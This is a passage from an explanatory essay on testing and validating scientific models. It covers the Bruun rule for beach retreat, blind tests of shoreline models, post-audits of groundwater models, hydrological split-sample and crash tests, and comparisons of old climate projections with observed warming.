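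This was a hard test for the rule, because the beach has 43 groynes (barriers that stick out into the sea and trap sand) and engineers have also added sand to it. Before the groynes, the shore was retreating. Seenath and Dale acknowledge that Bruun designed the rule to estimate the effect of the sea alone. Their result shows how badly the rule can fail on a managed beach, but not whether it works on an untouched one. They cite recent studies that applied the rule to managed coasts in Japan, Egypt and Malaysia.

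### Adding the missing sand

Defenders have also extended the formula. The simplest extension adds a term $V$ for the sand that each metre of coast loses to other causes, with a gain counted as negative:

$$R = \frac{S \times L + V}{h + B}$$

In the first analyst's version of the invented beach, a gain of 250 cubic metres would cancel the retreat. Engineers can use the formula this way to work out how much sand to add. Rosati and colleagues went further and dropped Bruun's assumption that all the eroded sand moves offshore. In their version, some or all of it can move inland, as happens when storms wash sand over the top of a beach. They cautioned that nobody yet understood this movement well enough to make the best use of the method.

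The extended rule is more realistic but easier to misuse. If the shoreline of the invented beach advanced by 5 m instead of retreating by the predicted 25 m, a gain of 300 cubic metres of sand per metre of coast would account for the whole difference. Surveyors who had measured a gain of that size would have explained the error. But if the analyst had only calculated the gain from the error, the same method would make the formula fit any beach, so the fit would be no evidence for the rule. As with the two aquifers, the problem is non-uniqueness, because a wrong rule plus the right amount of unmeasured sand gives the same shoreline as a correct rule.

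### Will half the world's beaches vanish?

In March 2020, Michalis Vousdoukas of the European Union's Joint Research Centre and his colleagues published a projection for sandy beaches worldwide. They calculated the effect of sea-level rise with a modified Bruun rule and added the shoreline trend that satellites had recorded at each place. They counted a beach as seriously threatened if its shoreline was projected to retreat by more than 100 m. By 2100, almost half of the world's sandy beaches could be in that group.

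The news agency AFP ran the story as *Half of world's beaches could vanish by 2100* (2020). Vousdoukas was more careful in Science Focus' *Half of beaches could be lost to sea level rise*, saying that around half would "experience erosion that is more than 100 metres". But the stronger claim was already in the scientific paper, which referred to the "near extinction" of almost half of the world's sandy beaches.

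*Sandy beaches can survive sea-level rise*, a rebuttal by Cooper, Pilkey and nine other coastal scientists, made one objection that follows from the Bruun rule itself. Under the rule, the beach profile keeps its shape as it moves, so a beach that has retreated 100 m is still a beach. It disappears only if something behind it, such as a sea wall or a cliff, stops it from moving inland. In south-west France, the shoreline had already retreated by more than 100 m and the beaches were still wide.

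Cooper and colleagues also objected to several of the numbers. Vousdoukas's team had treated any seabed gentler than 1 in 300 as if it sloped at 1 in 300, to avoid enormous retreats, and had multiplied each retreat by a random correction factor between 0.1 and 1, with a median of 0.75. On the invented beach, that factor turns the first analyst's 25 m into anything from 2.5 to 25 m. Cooper and colleagues found no evidence for the spread of values, and called the 100 m threshold arbitrary too. They said the paper caused unnecessary alarm, which might lead governments to adopt the wrong policies.

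Vousdoukas, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2020) replied to Cooper's team that they had studied how far shorelines would retreat, not how wide beaches would be. Beaches could move inland freely after the last ice age, but people have since built behind many of them, and many popular beaches have less than 100 m of room to move. Even the French example depended on people, because a dune management programme had run there since the 1980s. Vousdoukas's team thought the claim that beaches "will survive" lacked evidence and could give coastal communities a false sense of security.

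Both sides agreed that sea walls and similar defences were the biggest threat to beaches, so whether a beach survives depends largely on what is behind it. Nobody had worldwide data on that. Without it, a projected retreat of 100 m doesn't support either the headline that half of all beaches could vanish or the assurance that beaches will survive.

The reply was weaker on the evidence for the rule. Vousdoukas and colleagues wrote that several reviews had confirmed the rule's "qualitative validity", meaning that the profile does move upwards and inland if no other sand comes or goes. One of the three reviews they cited came from an international working group in 1991. That group concluded that existing studies "have not convincingly demonstrated the validity of the Bruun Rule", as Rosati and colleagues report. Both statements can be true, because the rule might get the direction of the change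 right but not the amount, but a projection of the shoreline in 2100 needs the amount to be right too.

The correction factor's values were based on studies that compared the Bruun rule with models containing more physics. One study used both methods to estimate how far Narrabeen beach in Sydney would retreat by 2100, and the Bruun rule gave a much larger figure. The comparison shows that the two models disagree, but nobody can yet observe the beach in 2100 to check which is closer to the truth, so a correction taken from it is still ungrounded.

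### "No better way"

Vousdoukas and colleagues also argued that there was "at present no better way" to project how shorelines will change worldwide. The alternatives their critics mentioned needed detailed data about each site, and most were extensions of the Bruun rule. Rosati and colleagues had similarly complained that the 2004 paper called for abandoning the rule without offering a meaningful replacement. Cooper and colleagues replied, in effect, that the many earlier uses of the rule were also mistakes and so did not justify another.

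The lack of a better method justifies using the rule only if the rule does better than no model at all. In New York, assuming no change would have produced far smaller errors than the rule did. Planners can instead give a wide range or pay to survey the places that matter most. But a government deciding which parts of a long coast to survey first has to rank them somehow, and even a rough method may help.

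Brodie, Stokes and colleagues (2025) recommended the rule for this purpose after studying 31 dune sites in Cornwall, in south-west England, where some dunes were retreating by 3.7 m a year and others were advancing by 1.6 m. They wrote that this variety supported scepticism about using the rule over long periods. But they advised managers to start with the Bruun rule combined with observed trends until better models exist, and to apply more detailed models where the first results look worrying. Gerd Masselink, a co-author, had also signed the 2020 rebuttal.

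Official advice in Australia is now similar. CoastAdapt's *The Bruun Rule* (2026) allows the rule as a first-pass screening tool but advises against using it on its own to predict shoreline positions, set development controls or support statutory decisions. It also states that most Australian coasts do not meet the rule's conditions and that the rule can underestimate or overestimate retreat. Underestimates matter more in screening, because a beach that looks safe at the first stage may never be studied more closely. Checking observed trends, as in the Cornish approach, would catch some of these cases.

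In 2026, Coastal Wiki reported that "no convincing field validation or falsification" of the original rule was available. Coastal scientists had been using it for more than seventy years.

### The ShoreShop blind tests

Other shoreline models have undergone blind tests, which AI evaluators could also run. In the ShoreShop competition, modellers had to predict the movements of a real beach.

*Blind testing of shoreline evolution models* (Montaño, Coco and colleagues, 2020) describes the first round, which used data from Tairua beach in New Zealand. The organisers gave the modellers shoreline positions from 1999 to 2014 and withheld the next three years. The 19 models generally did worse on the withheld years than on the calibration years, and the drop was largest for some of the machine-learning models. On some measures, a straight trend line did better than several of the models.

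The second round was harder. *Benchmarking shoreline prediction models over multi-decadal timescales* (Mao, Coco and colleagues, 2025) reports on 34 models of Curl Curl, a beach about 1 km long in Sydney that the entrants knew only as BeachX. They received wave and sea-level data, along with satellite records of the shoreline's position from 1999 to 2018. They had to predict the shoreline for 2019 to 2023 and reconstruct it for 1951 to 1998. All 34 models attempted the first task and 29 attempted the second.

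The best models had errors of about 10 m. The shoreline positions measured by satellite are only accurate to about 8.9 m, so the test could hardly have revealed a better model. The results were good at the two ends of the beach and much poorer in the middle, where the real movements were about as small as the errors in the data. Some of the best models over five years were among the worst over fifty. The organisers had only six observations from before 1986 to check the models against.

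After the organisers released the hidden data, some teams sent in new versions, and all but one of these were more accurate. The teams had also learned better ways to prepare their data, so hindsight may not explain all of the improvement. Mao and colleagues still left the new versions out of the blind results.

The success may not carry over to other coasts. Tairua and Curl Curl are natural beaches between headlands, without engineering works or large sources of new sand. The US Geological Survey, which developed one of the top models, also stressed that shorelines behave differently from site to site.

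### Why nobody could score the projections to 2100

Both rounds also included projections to 2100. In the first, the results "diverged drastically", and Montaño and colleagues decided not to present them. In the second, 20 models produced projections. Mao and colleagues analysed the 15 that included sea-level rise, but could not score them because there are no observations yet to compare them with.

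They looked instead at whether the sea would reach the foot of today's dunes. At the northern end and in the middle of the beach, only one of the 15 models predicted an average shoreline that far inland in the last years of the century. At the southern end, four did. With seasonal swings included, seven predicted that the water would reach the dunes at the southern end at some point in those years, so a council deciding whether to allow building there would find the models almost evenly split.

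When the models do agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mao and colleagues note that the hybrid models, which combine simple physical rules with parameters fitted to data, rely heavily on the Bruun rule for the effect of sea-level rise. Two models that share the rule will share its errors, so they can agree and still both be wrong.

The blind tests could not expose such errors. The active part of the profile at Curl Curl has a slope of 0.022, so according to the Bruun rule each centimetre of sea-level rise moves the shoreline inland by about 45 cm. If the sea rose by 2 cm during the five-year test, the shoreline would retreat by about 0.9 m, too little to detect among errors of 10 m. If it rose by half a metre by 2100, the retreat would be about 23 m. A model with a poor formula for sea-level rise could therefore do very well in the competition, and the mistake would become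 apparent only decades later.

Mao and colleagues expect that longer satellite records will soon let researchers test alternatives to the Bruun rule.

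## What happened when water models were checked against later events?

By the 1980s, some predictions about groundwater were old enough to compare with what had happened. After making such comparisons, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), two hydrologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS), argued in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* that a groundwater model is a scientific hypothesis, so a test can show that it is wrong but never that it is right. They took this view from the philosopher Karl Popper, as Bredehoeft and Konikow explained in *Ground-water models* (1993).

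Konikow and Bredehoeft based their argument less on logic than on three places where models had had problems. They still wanted hydrologists to keep modelling, because they thought finding a model's errors was the way to improve it. Oreskes and her colleagues relied on Konikow and Bredehoeft's paper two years later.

### South Dakota, New Mexico and California

The Dakota Aquifer is a layer of sandstone under South Dakota. Settlers drilled into it in the 1880s, and the water was under such pressure that it flowed out without pumping. The geologist N. H. Darton mapped the pressure and concluded that water entered the sandstone in the Black Hills in the west and flowed through it for hundreds of miles to the farms in the east.

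The numbers did not add up, as the Groundwater Project's *Saga of the Dakota Aquifer* recounts. Hydrologists calculate the flow through rock with Darcy's law:

$$Q = K\,i\,A$$

Darcy's law states that $Q = KiA$, where $Q$ is the volume of water that flows through a cross-section of the aquifer per unit of time, $K$ is the hydraulic conductivity, $i$ is the slope of the water pressure along the aquifer and $A$ is the area of the cross-section. For a strip of the aquifer 9.7 km wide and 18 m thick, the law gives about 1.9 cubic metres a minute. Wells along the strip took an average of 11.4 cubic metres a minute between 1886 and 1923.

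In 1928 the hydrologist Meinzer proposed that the missing water came out of the sandstone itself, which compressed as the pressure fell. The layer only had to thin by 11 cm to supply that water for 38 years. Aquifers do store water this way, and hydrologists still use the idea. But Darton had also mentioned that some water must leak through the supposedly impermeable rock around the sandstone, and his successors forgot this for decades. *Regional flow in the Dakota aquifer* (Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly, 1983) modelled the whole system and found that leakage was dominant. Measurements of the surrounding rock had apparently missed the fractures that carry the water.

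Compression and leakage can each supply missing water, so Bredehoeft and his colleagues could not distinguish between them using the totals alone. They therefore simulated how sulfate would spread through the system. The result matched the present sulfate pattern reasonably well, which made them more confident in the leakage explanation.

The US Department of Energy planned to bury radioactive waste in beds of salt at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. It had to show that releases would stay within legal limits for 10,000 years, which is too long for anyone to check the prediction. In *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), a National Research Council committee reviewed the department's 1992 model of the groundwater above the salt, which could carry away any waste that escaped. The committee warned that several accounts of the rock can match a short field test and still lead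 to widely different predictions over the life of the repository.

In the model, water flowed horizontally through a layer of dolomite, generally from north to south. But the water becomes less salty in that direction, and geochemists knew of no plausible process that would cause this in a sealed layer. Water levels had also been rising for several years without an adequate explanation. The committee reasoned that if water was leaking in from above or below, the calibrated model must contain other errors that made up for the missing leak. The committee still expected the department to be able to show that the site met the rules, partly because the flow above the salt matters only if a significant amount of waste gets that far.

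The third case came from the upper Coachella Valley in California. Pumping had lowered the water table around Palm Springs, water managers had begun to refill the aquifer with Colorado River water, and a 1978 study had modelled the effects. In 1985 and 1986 the water level in the recharge area rose by 300 to 400 feet (about 90 to 120 m). In *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, Reichard and Meadows (1992) could reproduce the response only by raising the model's storage coefficient from 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15.

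The storage coefficient is the depth of water, in metres, that the aquifer takes in when the water table rises by one metre. If no water flowed away sideways, adding 2 m of water would raise the water table by 100 m with the old value, but by only 13 to 20 m with the new values. The years after 1978 were also wetter than the period used for the original estimates. The recharge water also seemed to move much faster through the top of the aquifer than lower down, a difference that a two-dimensional model cannot represent.

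### What the post-audits found

A post-audit compares a model's predictions, years later, with what happened. In a note to their 1994 paper, Oreskes and colleagues reported on five post-audits that Anderson and Woessner had reviewed in 1992. None of the models had accurately predicted the future. Five is a small sample, and hydrologists may be more likely to audit a model that has visibly gone wrong. The individual studies are more informative than the count, because the models failed for different reasons.

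A 1968 model of central Arizona used records from 1923 to 1964 to predict how water levels would change over the next ten years. In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) checked the predictions at 77 wells. The predicted declines were too large by 73 feet (22 m) on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 m). The average error arose mainly because the modellers had badly misjudged how much water people would pump. This doesn't explain the variation between wells, because the worst predictions were not in the places with the worst pumping estimates. Even with the right pumping total, the model could have predicted the average decline correctly and still been wrong by tens of feet at many wells. Konikow suspected that the model was also too simple, since it was two-dimensional and ignored the sinking of the land.

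A 1965 model of the Blue River Basin in Nebraska did better, but partly by luck, because its errors largely cancelled. The water-level declines it predicted for 1982 were similar in size to those measured. However, the USGS report *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes a post-audit which found that farmers had pumped far more than the modellers expected. With the true amount of pumping, the model would have predicted much larger declines than occurred, because its storage coefficient was too low and it underestimated how much water came from other sources, such as streams.

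Correcting the pumping figures therefore removes the average error in Arizona and creates a large one in Nebraska. Someone who compared only the predicted and measured water levels would have rejected the Arizona model and trusted the Nebraska one. A hydrologist has to rerun the old model with the real pumping before drawing either conclusion.

The Nebraska modellers also had too little history to learn from. By 1965, water levels had fallen significantly only in the north of the basin, so the records showed little about how the aquifer responds to heavy pumping. According to the USGS, post-audits commonly find that the calibration period was too short. A process too weak to notice under light pumping can become important under heavy pumping. *Valid Now. Valid Later?* describes the same problem with several regional models in Texas, which worked well when they were calibrated but gave unrealistic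 results for aquifers under greater stress than any in the records.

More years of data may not help if the modeller has the wrong idea of how the system works. In the model of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota, 98 to 99% of the pumped water came from leakage from the aquifer above it. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, which covers 1976 to 1998, puts the share at 33%, with most of the rest flowing in sideways. Yet the post-audit rates it a good model for the data its builders had, and they could not have found the mistake by checking their work more carefully.

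In *The conceptualization model problem* (2005), Bredehoeft later tried to estimate how often this happens. He defined a "surprise" as new data that show the accepted picture of a site to be wrong. From what he called limited evidence, he found surprises in 20 to 30% of model analyses. If a regulator relied on four models, each with an independent 25% chance of a surprise, the chance of having no surprises would be about 32%. The true rate of surprises may be higher, because they can be found only where someone collects new data.

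Bredehoeft advised hydrologists to gather as much data as they could, by several different methods, and to accept that their understanding might change dramatically. He saw no other ready remedy, but he did not conclude that models were useless.

A more recent post-audit had a better result. Engineers building a motorway at Silkeborg in Denmark had to lower a shallow water table, and they used a model in the design. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* (2023) found that the volumes they had to pump were close to the original predictions. This was an easier test than the one in Arizona, because pumping was the quantity to predict and the predictions didn't depend on guessing what farmers would do for a decade.

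The excavations at Silkeborg also exposed the ground, so the modellers could correct the geology in their model. The typical error against the water-level records fell from 2.38 m to 1.79 m. They then calibrated another version that also accounted for the pumping and drawdown during construction, and its error was 2.26 m, according to the post-audit. This last version used the most evidence, but it looks worse than the one before it when judged by water levels alone, because it also had to fit other data.

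### "Engineering confidence"

The French hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and his colleagues Combes and Goblet replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft's paper the same year. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2022) reviews the dispute thirty years later. De Marsily's team thought that Popper's argument overlooked most of what a groundwater model contains. No one seriously expects to refute the conservation of mass, which requires that water entering an aquifer either stays there or leaves. Darcy's law is an empirical observation that holds in very many cases, and its rare errors seldom matter.

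The French team thought the uncertain parts were the parameters and the geometry of the rock. Modellers could test those by predicting data they had not used for calibration, and each success would justify more confidence. The team did not ask for certainty and said it would be satisfied with "engineering confidence". Oreskes and her colleagues commended this honesty.

Konikow and Bredehoeft answered that the word "valid" misled the public and made hydrogeologists "look foolish to our scientific colleagues". They agreed that post-audits were useful. In 1986, Konikow had called a post-audit a valuable method of "verifying" a model, using a word he now wanted to abolish. Their employer, the USGS, took their side in February 1993, when its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* told staff to adopt their terms, such as "history matching" and "model evaluation". It added that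 the choice of words would not affect how much confidence a model deserved.

The post-audits partly support the French team. None of the failures described above came from a breakdown of Darcy's law or the conservation of mass, and in South Dakota those two laws revealed the missing water. But they did not show where the water came from. Two modellers can both apply Darcy's law and still disagree about whether a sandstone is compressing or the rock around it is leaking.

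Testing a model on unseen data also shows only how it performs under the conditions those data cover. The Texas modellers had checked their models as well as calibrating them, but both steps used conditions the aquifers had already experienced.

### Explaining and predicting

Andréassian points out that neither side defined "valid" precisely. He thinks they could easily misunderstand each other because a model can be valid in two ways. It has explanatory validity if it soundly explains how the system works, and predictive validity if its numbers match measurements. He wants hydrologists to judge the two separately, as Caswell did in 1976. The statistician Galit Shmueli developed the distinction in 2010 and observed that anyone can see whether a model predicts accurately, but an explanation can never be confirmed and is harder to contradict.

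In 1982 the Nebraska model would have done fairly well on prediction but badly on explanation. As in the case of the town that wanted to keep its cellars dry, the model's faults would start to matter when someone used it to plan more pumping.

Andréassian concludes that validation is both possible and necessary. He thinks modellers should judge a model in light of its purpose and the area and period it covers. They should at least test its predictions on measurements they did not use for calibration, and possibly on ones that require it to extrapolate further. He also likes Refsgaard and Knudsen's 1996 definition, under which a modeller can validate a model of a particular site by showing that its errors stay within acceptable limits outside the calibration period. This cannot validate the general modelling program, because the next site may be different.

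Andréassian accepts Oreskes's point that "evaluation" would be a better word, but doubts that people will adopt it. He notes that French speakers learned to say *ordinateur* instead of "computer" but never gave up "sport" for the old French *desport*.

### Klemeš's four tests

Hydrologists who study rivers had been working on making such tests harder. Many of their models calculate a river's flow from the rain that falls on its catchment, the area of land that drains into it. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, Klemeš (1986) proposed four tests and wanted modellers to choose among them according to the difficulty of the job. Suppose two neighbouring rivers, A and B, both have records that include wet and dry periods.

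| Test | Calibrate on | Predict | A use it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | River A, one period | River A, another period | Filling a gap in A's record |
| Proxy-basin | River A | River B | Estimating the flow of a river that has no gauge |
| Differential split-sample | River A, wet years | River A, dry years | Estimating A's flow in a drier climate |
| Proxy-basin differential | River A, wet years | River B, dry years | Estimating the flow of an ungauged river in a drier climate |

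A model used only to fill a gap in a record does not need to pass the last test, but one that has passed only the first provides little basis for advising a government on climate change. Klemeš did not claim the scheme was original, since splitting a record was already routine. He also called its power "rather modest". Even a model that passes completely has met only a necessary condition for the job, because the real task may differ from the test in some way nobody thought of.

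Klemeš said in print that he hoped the tests would discourage exaggerated claims. But many years later he wrote privately to Andréassian and his colleagues that he had always known modellers would avoid the tests "under whatever excuses available". He said that those who wanted to sell their models knew the models would fail. By the end of 2021, other researchers had cited Klemeš's paper more than 750 times, and Andréassian reports a revival of interest in split-sample tests over the previous decade.

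### Crash tests on 216 Australian catchments

Andréassian, one of the people behind the revival, argued with colleagues in 2009 that hydrologists should copy the car industry, which crashes some of its own cars to learn from the damage. In *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* (2012), Coron, Andréassian and colleagues tested three river models on 216 catchments in south-east Australia, where rainfall can differ a lot from one decade to the next. The models were simple, with four to seven adjustable parameters each.

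Coron's team calibrated each model on each ten-year stretch of a catchment's record, then tested it on all the ten-year stretches that didn't overlap with that one, rather than choosing a wet period and a dry one in advance. Most catchments had enough data for 156 such tests. The team could then sort the results by rainfall or temperature to see which kind of change reduced the models' accuracy most.

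A model may do badly in a test period simply because that period is hard to model. To allow for this, they compared two errors for the same period:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{error with parameters from another period}}{\text{error with parameters fitted to this period}} - 1$$

A loss of 0.2 means that using parameters calibrated on another period made the error 20% larger than it had to be. The median loss was 18 to 20% when the two periods had a similar climate. When the calibration period was 15% wetter than the test period, the loss rose to about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. An ordinary split-sample test would therefore have shown only about half to two thirds of the loss to expect in a drier climate.

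The models also got the total amount of water wrong. Those calibrated in wet periods predicted too much flow in dry ones, and those calibrated in dry periods predicted too little in wet ones. Where average rainfall differed by 10 to 20% between the two periods, the total was typically wrong by about 20%. Rivers in this region are hard to model because so little of the rain reaches them. The study's median figures are 860 mm of rain and 120 mm of runoff a year. In a catchment with those figures, the other 740 mm mostly evaporates or passes through plants, and an error of 24 mm, or about 3%, in estimating that part makes the predicted river flow wrong by 20%.

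On many of these rivers, the 1980s were wetter than average and the last years of the record, up to 2006, were much drier. A water supplier that calibrated its model in the 1980s could have planned for more water than the rivers later carried.

The results differed widely between rivers, which the averages don't show. On the Rose River, the loss stayed about the same whether the calibration period was wetter or drier than the test period. On Pranjip Creek, it depended strongly on the change in rainfall. Coron and colleagues noticed that the worst cases were in catchments where little of the rain becomes runoff, but they could not otherwise predict the loss from a catchment's characteristics, so a planner has to run the test on the river in question.

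Even this large study covered only part of Klemeš's scheme, because the team never tested one river's parameters on another. They also could not test a climate outside the range of the records.

### Beven's limits of acceptability

Coron's team gave each model one best set of parameters for each period. The hydrologist Keith Beven objects to looking for a single best version. Because of non-uniqueness, which he calls equifinality, the best-fitting version may be no better than some of the discarded ones. Beven also prefers to ask why a version should be kept rather than whether a model is valid. In his approach, the modeller first decides how large an error is acceptable, given the model's purpose and the quality of the measurements. The modeller then tries many versions, rejects those outside the limits and keeps all the rest.

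The cooling coffee from the first section is an example. Calibrating the model to the reading of 62 °C at ten minutes gave a single prediction of 45 °C at twenty minutes. But if the thermometer is accurate only to within 1 °C, every cooling rate $k$ from 0.0487 to 0.0535 is consistent with that reading, because each gives a temperature between 61 and 63 °C at ten minutes. These rates predict temperatures between 44.0 and 46.4 °C at twenty minutes.

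If the second reading is 46 °C, the true temperature lies between 45 and 47 °C. The modeller rejects the values of $k$ above about 0.0515 and keeps the others for the next prediction. If the second reading is 50 °C, the modeller rejects every value of $k$. Either the reading is wrong or the equation omits something, perhaps a lid that someone put on the cup. Someone who recalibrated $k$ after each reading could have missed this, because a lower $k$ would fit the new reading.

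A regulator who receives results from every version of the model that fits the data can see how much those results disagree. For the waste site in New Mexico, that would mean keeping every model of the rock that matches the field tests and asking whether the site is safe under all of them.

If the limits are too wide, almost every version survives and the range of predictions may be too broad to use, but if they are too narrow, the modeller may reject a good version because of a faulty gauge. Beven concedes that there are few rules about what counts as "fit" or "purpose". The method also cannot keep a version that nobody has tried. For example, varying the parameters of a two-dimensional model will not show what happens if water also moves up and down. The National Research Council's committee made a similar criticism of the 1992 assessment in New Mexico, which varied the parameters without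 adequately considering that the underlying picture of the flow might be wrong.

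## How did climate models earn trust without being verified?

In her essay on the role of models, Oreskes listed climate models among those that had never gone through the trial and error that made weather forecasts reliable. She also wrote that most long-range forecasts of other kinds that people later checked had failed, often quickly. Climate scientists have since checked many of their own old projections, and most held up.

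### Why the check comes too late

Weather and climate models rely on largely the same physics, as *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) points out. A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow, but a climate modeller has to wait years or decades for enough observations. A government setting emission limits today can't wait until 2100 to check a projection for that year.

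A few years of data are not enough to show the effect of greenhouse gases and other outside causes, because the climate also varies naturally. *Observed fingerprint of global warming exposes model biases in regional climate attribution* (Aru, Olonscheck and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many years of records it takes for that effect to stand out. In most places it takes about 30 to 35 years. In the Arctic it takes 10 to 15, and in parts of the Southern Ocean even 73 years of records were too few.

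Checking a model too early can mislead. Between 1998 and 2012, warming at the earth's surface seemed to pause while models kept projecting a rise. Anyone who audited the models in 2012 might have rejected them. Simpson and colleagues report that the pause looked most pronounced in an older dataset, and that the treatment of gaps in the Arctic readings was crucial. When modellers forced the tropical Pacific in a model to follow its observed temperatures, the model reproduced the slowdown. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* treats 15 years as the shortest reasonable period for comparing trends.

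### What scientists check in the meantime

Climate models are built on physical laws such as the conservation of energy. As with Darcy's law in groundwater, nobody expects these laws to fail, but they leave much undetermined. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and models correctly reproduce the rise in total vapour in the atmosphere. In dry regions they also show humidity near the ground rising at close to this rate, but according to Simpson and colleagues, observations there show no rise. The law behind the 7% figure does not determine whether dry ground can supply the extra vapour.

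Scientists therefore compare models with many separate quantities. Simpson and colleagues list 27, from marine heat waves to storm paths. They count ten successes, seven partial successes (mostly trends with the right direction but the wrong size), six clear discrepancies and four uncertain cases.

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others because they rule out a rival explanation. Early climate models predicted that greenhouse gases would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, and observations later showed both. If a brighter sun had caused the warming, the stratosphere should have warmed too.

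Scientists also check models against past climates. Records of the last thousand years, for example, help them judge whether a model's natural swings are about the right size, though they have to infer the old temperatures from indirect evidence. Past climates also help them estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, puts the likely range at 2.5 to 4.0 °C.

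### Seventeen old projections

The most direct evidence comes from comparing old forecasts with what happened. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) did this for climate models in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, as the post-audits had for water models. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a projected global temperature and the assumed future carbon dioxide, and found 14 projections, the oldest from 1970. They added one from each of the first three IPCC reports, the last published in 2001. They left a 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

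They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or the year the projection ended. A projection counted as consistent if the difference between the projected and observed trends could plausibly have been zero, given the uncertainties. Ten of the 17 were consistent. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because the modeller guessed wrongly about future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollution, in watts per square metre:

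$$TCR_{implied} = F_{2x}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing and $F_{2x}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. The result, the implied transient climate response, is roughly the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has doubled.

Suppose a model projected 0.30 °C of warming per decade from a forcing that grew by 0.60 watts per square metre per decade, but the forcing really grew by 0.40 watts and the earth warmed by 0.20 °C. The projected warming was 50% too high, yet both pairs of figures imply the same response, 1.85 °C of warming for a doubling of CO2. The projection was too high because it overestimated emissions, even though the model had the climate's response right.

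On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The 14 included five of the seven that had failed the first test. One projection that had passed the first test failed the second.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Even allowing for that, the model warmed roughly 20% too much per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). That excess is within the study's uncertainty, and some of it probably comes from comparing air temperatures in the models with water temperatures measured at sea.

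Separating errors in the climate model from errors in the emissions forecast matters because governments influence emissions. They need to know what will happen if emissions follow a given path, and a modeller's bad guess in 1988 about future methane has little bearing on that. The hydrologists who checked the Arizona and Nebraska models had to separate errors in modelling the aquifer from errors in forecasting the pumping for the same reason.

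It can also show when a model matched observations by luck. About four models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to a change in forcing. This ignores the heat that the oceans slowly absorb, so the models responded too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, and the temperatures came out right. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded from the study that current models get things right "for mostly the right reasons", and these older models are a reason to keep the qualifier "mostly".

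Modellers in the early 1970s could not have tuned their models to a warming trend, because many people then thought the world had been cooling. Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection in much the same way as Seenath and Dale scored the Bruun rule in New York. All 17 projections did better than assuming no change, with scores from 0.19 to 0.93 out of 1, whereas the Bruun rule had done far worse.

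There are several reasons for caution. The rise from 10 to 14 does not mean that the projections came closer to the observations on average, because the average score was 0.69 on both tests. The second test adds the uncertainty in the forcing, which widens the margin and makes the test easier to pass. The 17 projections also include three scenarios from Hansen's 1988 paper and two from his 1981 paper. None of the projections covers more than 40 years, and all of them concern only the global average temperature.

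### Two climates with the same past

Hausfather and colleagues looked at forecasts partly because a match with earlier records proves less. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 100 km wide in many recent models. Most clouds are much smaller, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas whose parameters they tune. If they consider the temperature record while tuning, the model's fit to that record is partly a result of the tuning, as with the coffee reading at ten minutes.

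Tuning can also hide an error that becomes important later. Aerosols, the tiny particles in smoke and industrial pollution, mostly cool the earth by reflecting sunlight, but nobody knows exactly how much. The two invented models in the table differ in how much aerosols cool the earth and in how strongly the climate responds. "Later" means a time when greenhouse gases have increased further and countries have cleaned up their air.

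| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas forcing so far (watts per m²) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aerosol forcing so far (watts per m²) | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Warming per watt of forcing | 0.8 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Warming so far | 1.2 °C | 1.2 °C |
| Later greenhouse gas forcing, with no aerosols (watts per m²) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Later warming | 4.0 °C | 2.5 °C |

Global temperatures so far are not enough to distinguish A from B, just as water levels were not enough to distinguish the two aquifers. Better aerosol measurements could distinguish A from B, and so could observations over the coming decades, because aerosol cooling has already begun to weaken.

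### Models that run hot

Some of the latest generation of climate models resemble Model A. Aru and colleagues studied seven models from this generation, with climate sensitivities ranging from about 2.6 to 5.6 °C. Only three fell within the IPCC's likely range. Climate scientists call the most sensitive models "hot models".

The models with lower sensitivity matched the observed pattern of warming better, and those with higher sensitivity tended to warm the northern middle and high latitudes too much. Aru and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the sample is only seven models, which also differ in other ways. Simpson and colleagues report that most simulations also warm the tropical lower atmosphere too much, probably in part because some models are too sensitive, though natural variation and measurement errors also contribute.

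Averaging all the models gives the ones that project unusually high warming the same weight as the rest. Researchers can judge those models against the IPCC's range because it also draws on measured warming and past climates.

### Regional trends that models miss

The largest known failure is in the tropical Pacific. Most models show the eastern side warming faster than the western over recent decades, but since 1979 the opposite has happened. Of the 495 simulations that Simpson and colleagues compared with observations, only one had a trend as large as the average observational estimate, and only 20 exceeded the lowest.

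Natural variation may account for part of the gap. Aru and colleagues conclude that it has offset warming in the central and eastern Pacific. But the models are supposed to simulate natural variation too, and very few of their runs resemble the real ocean.

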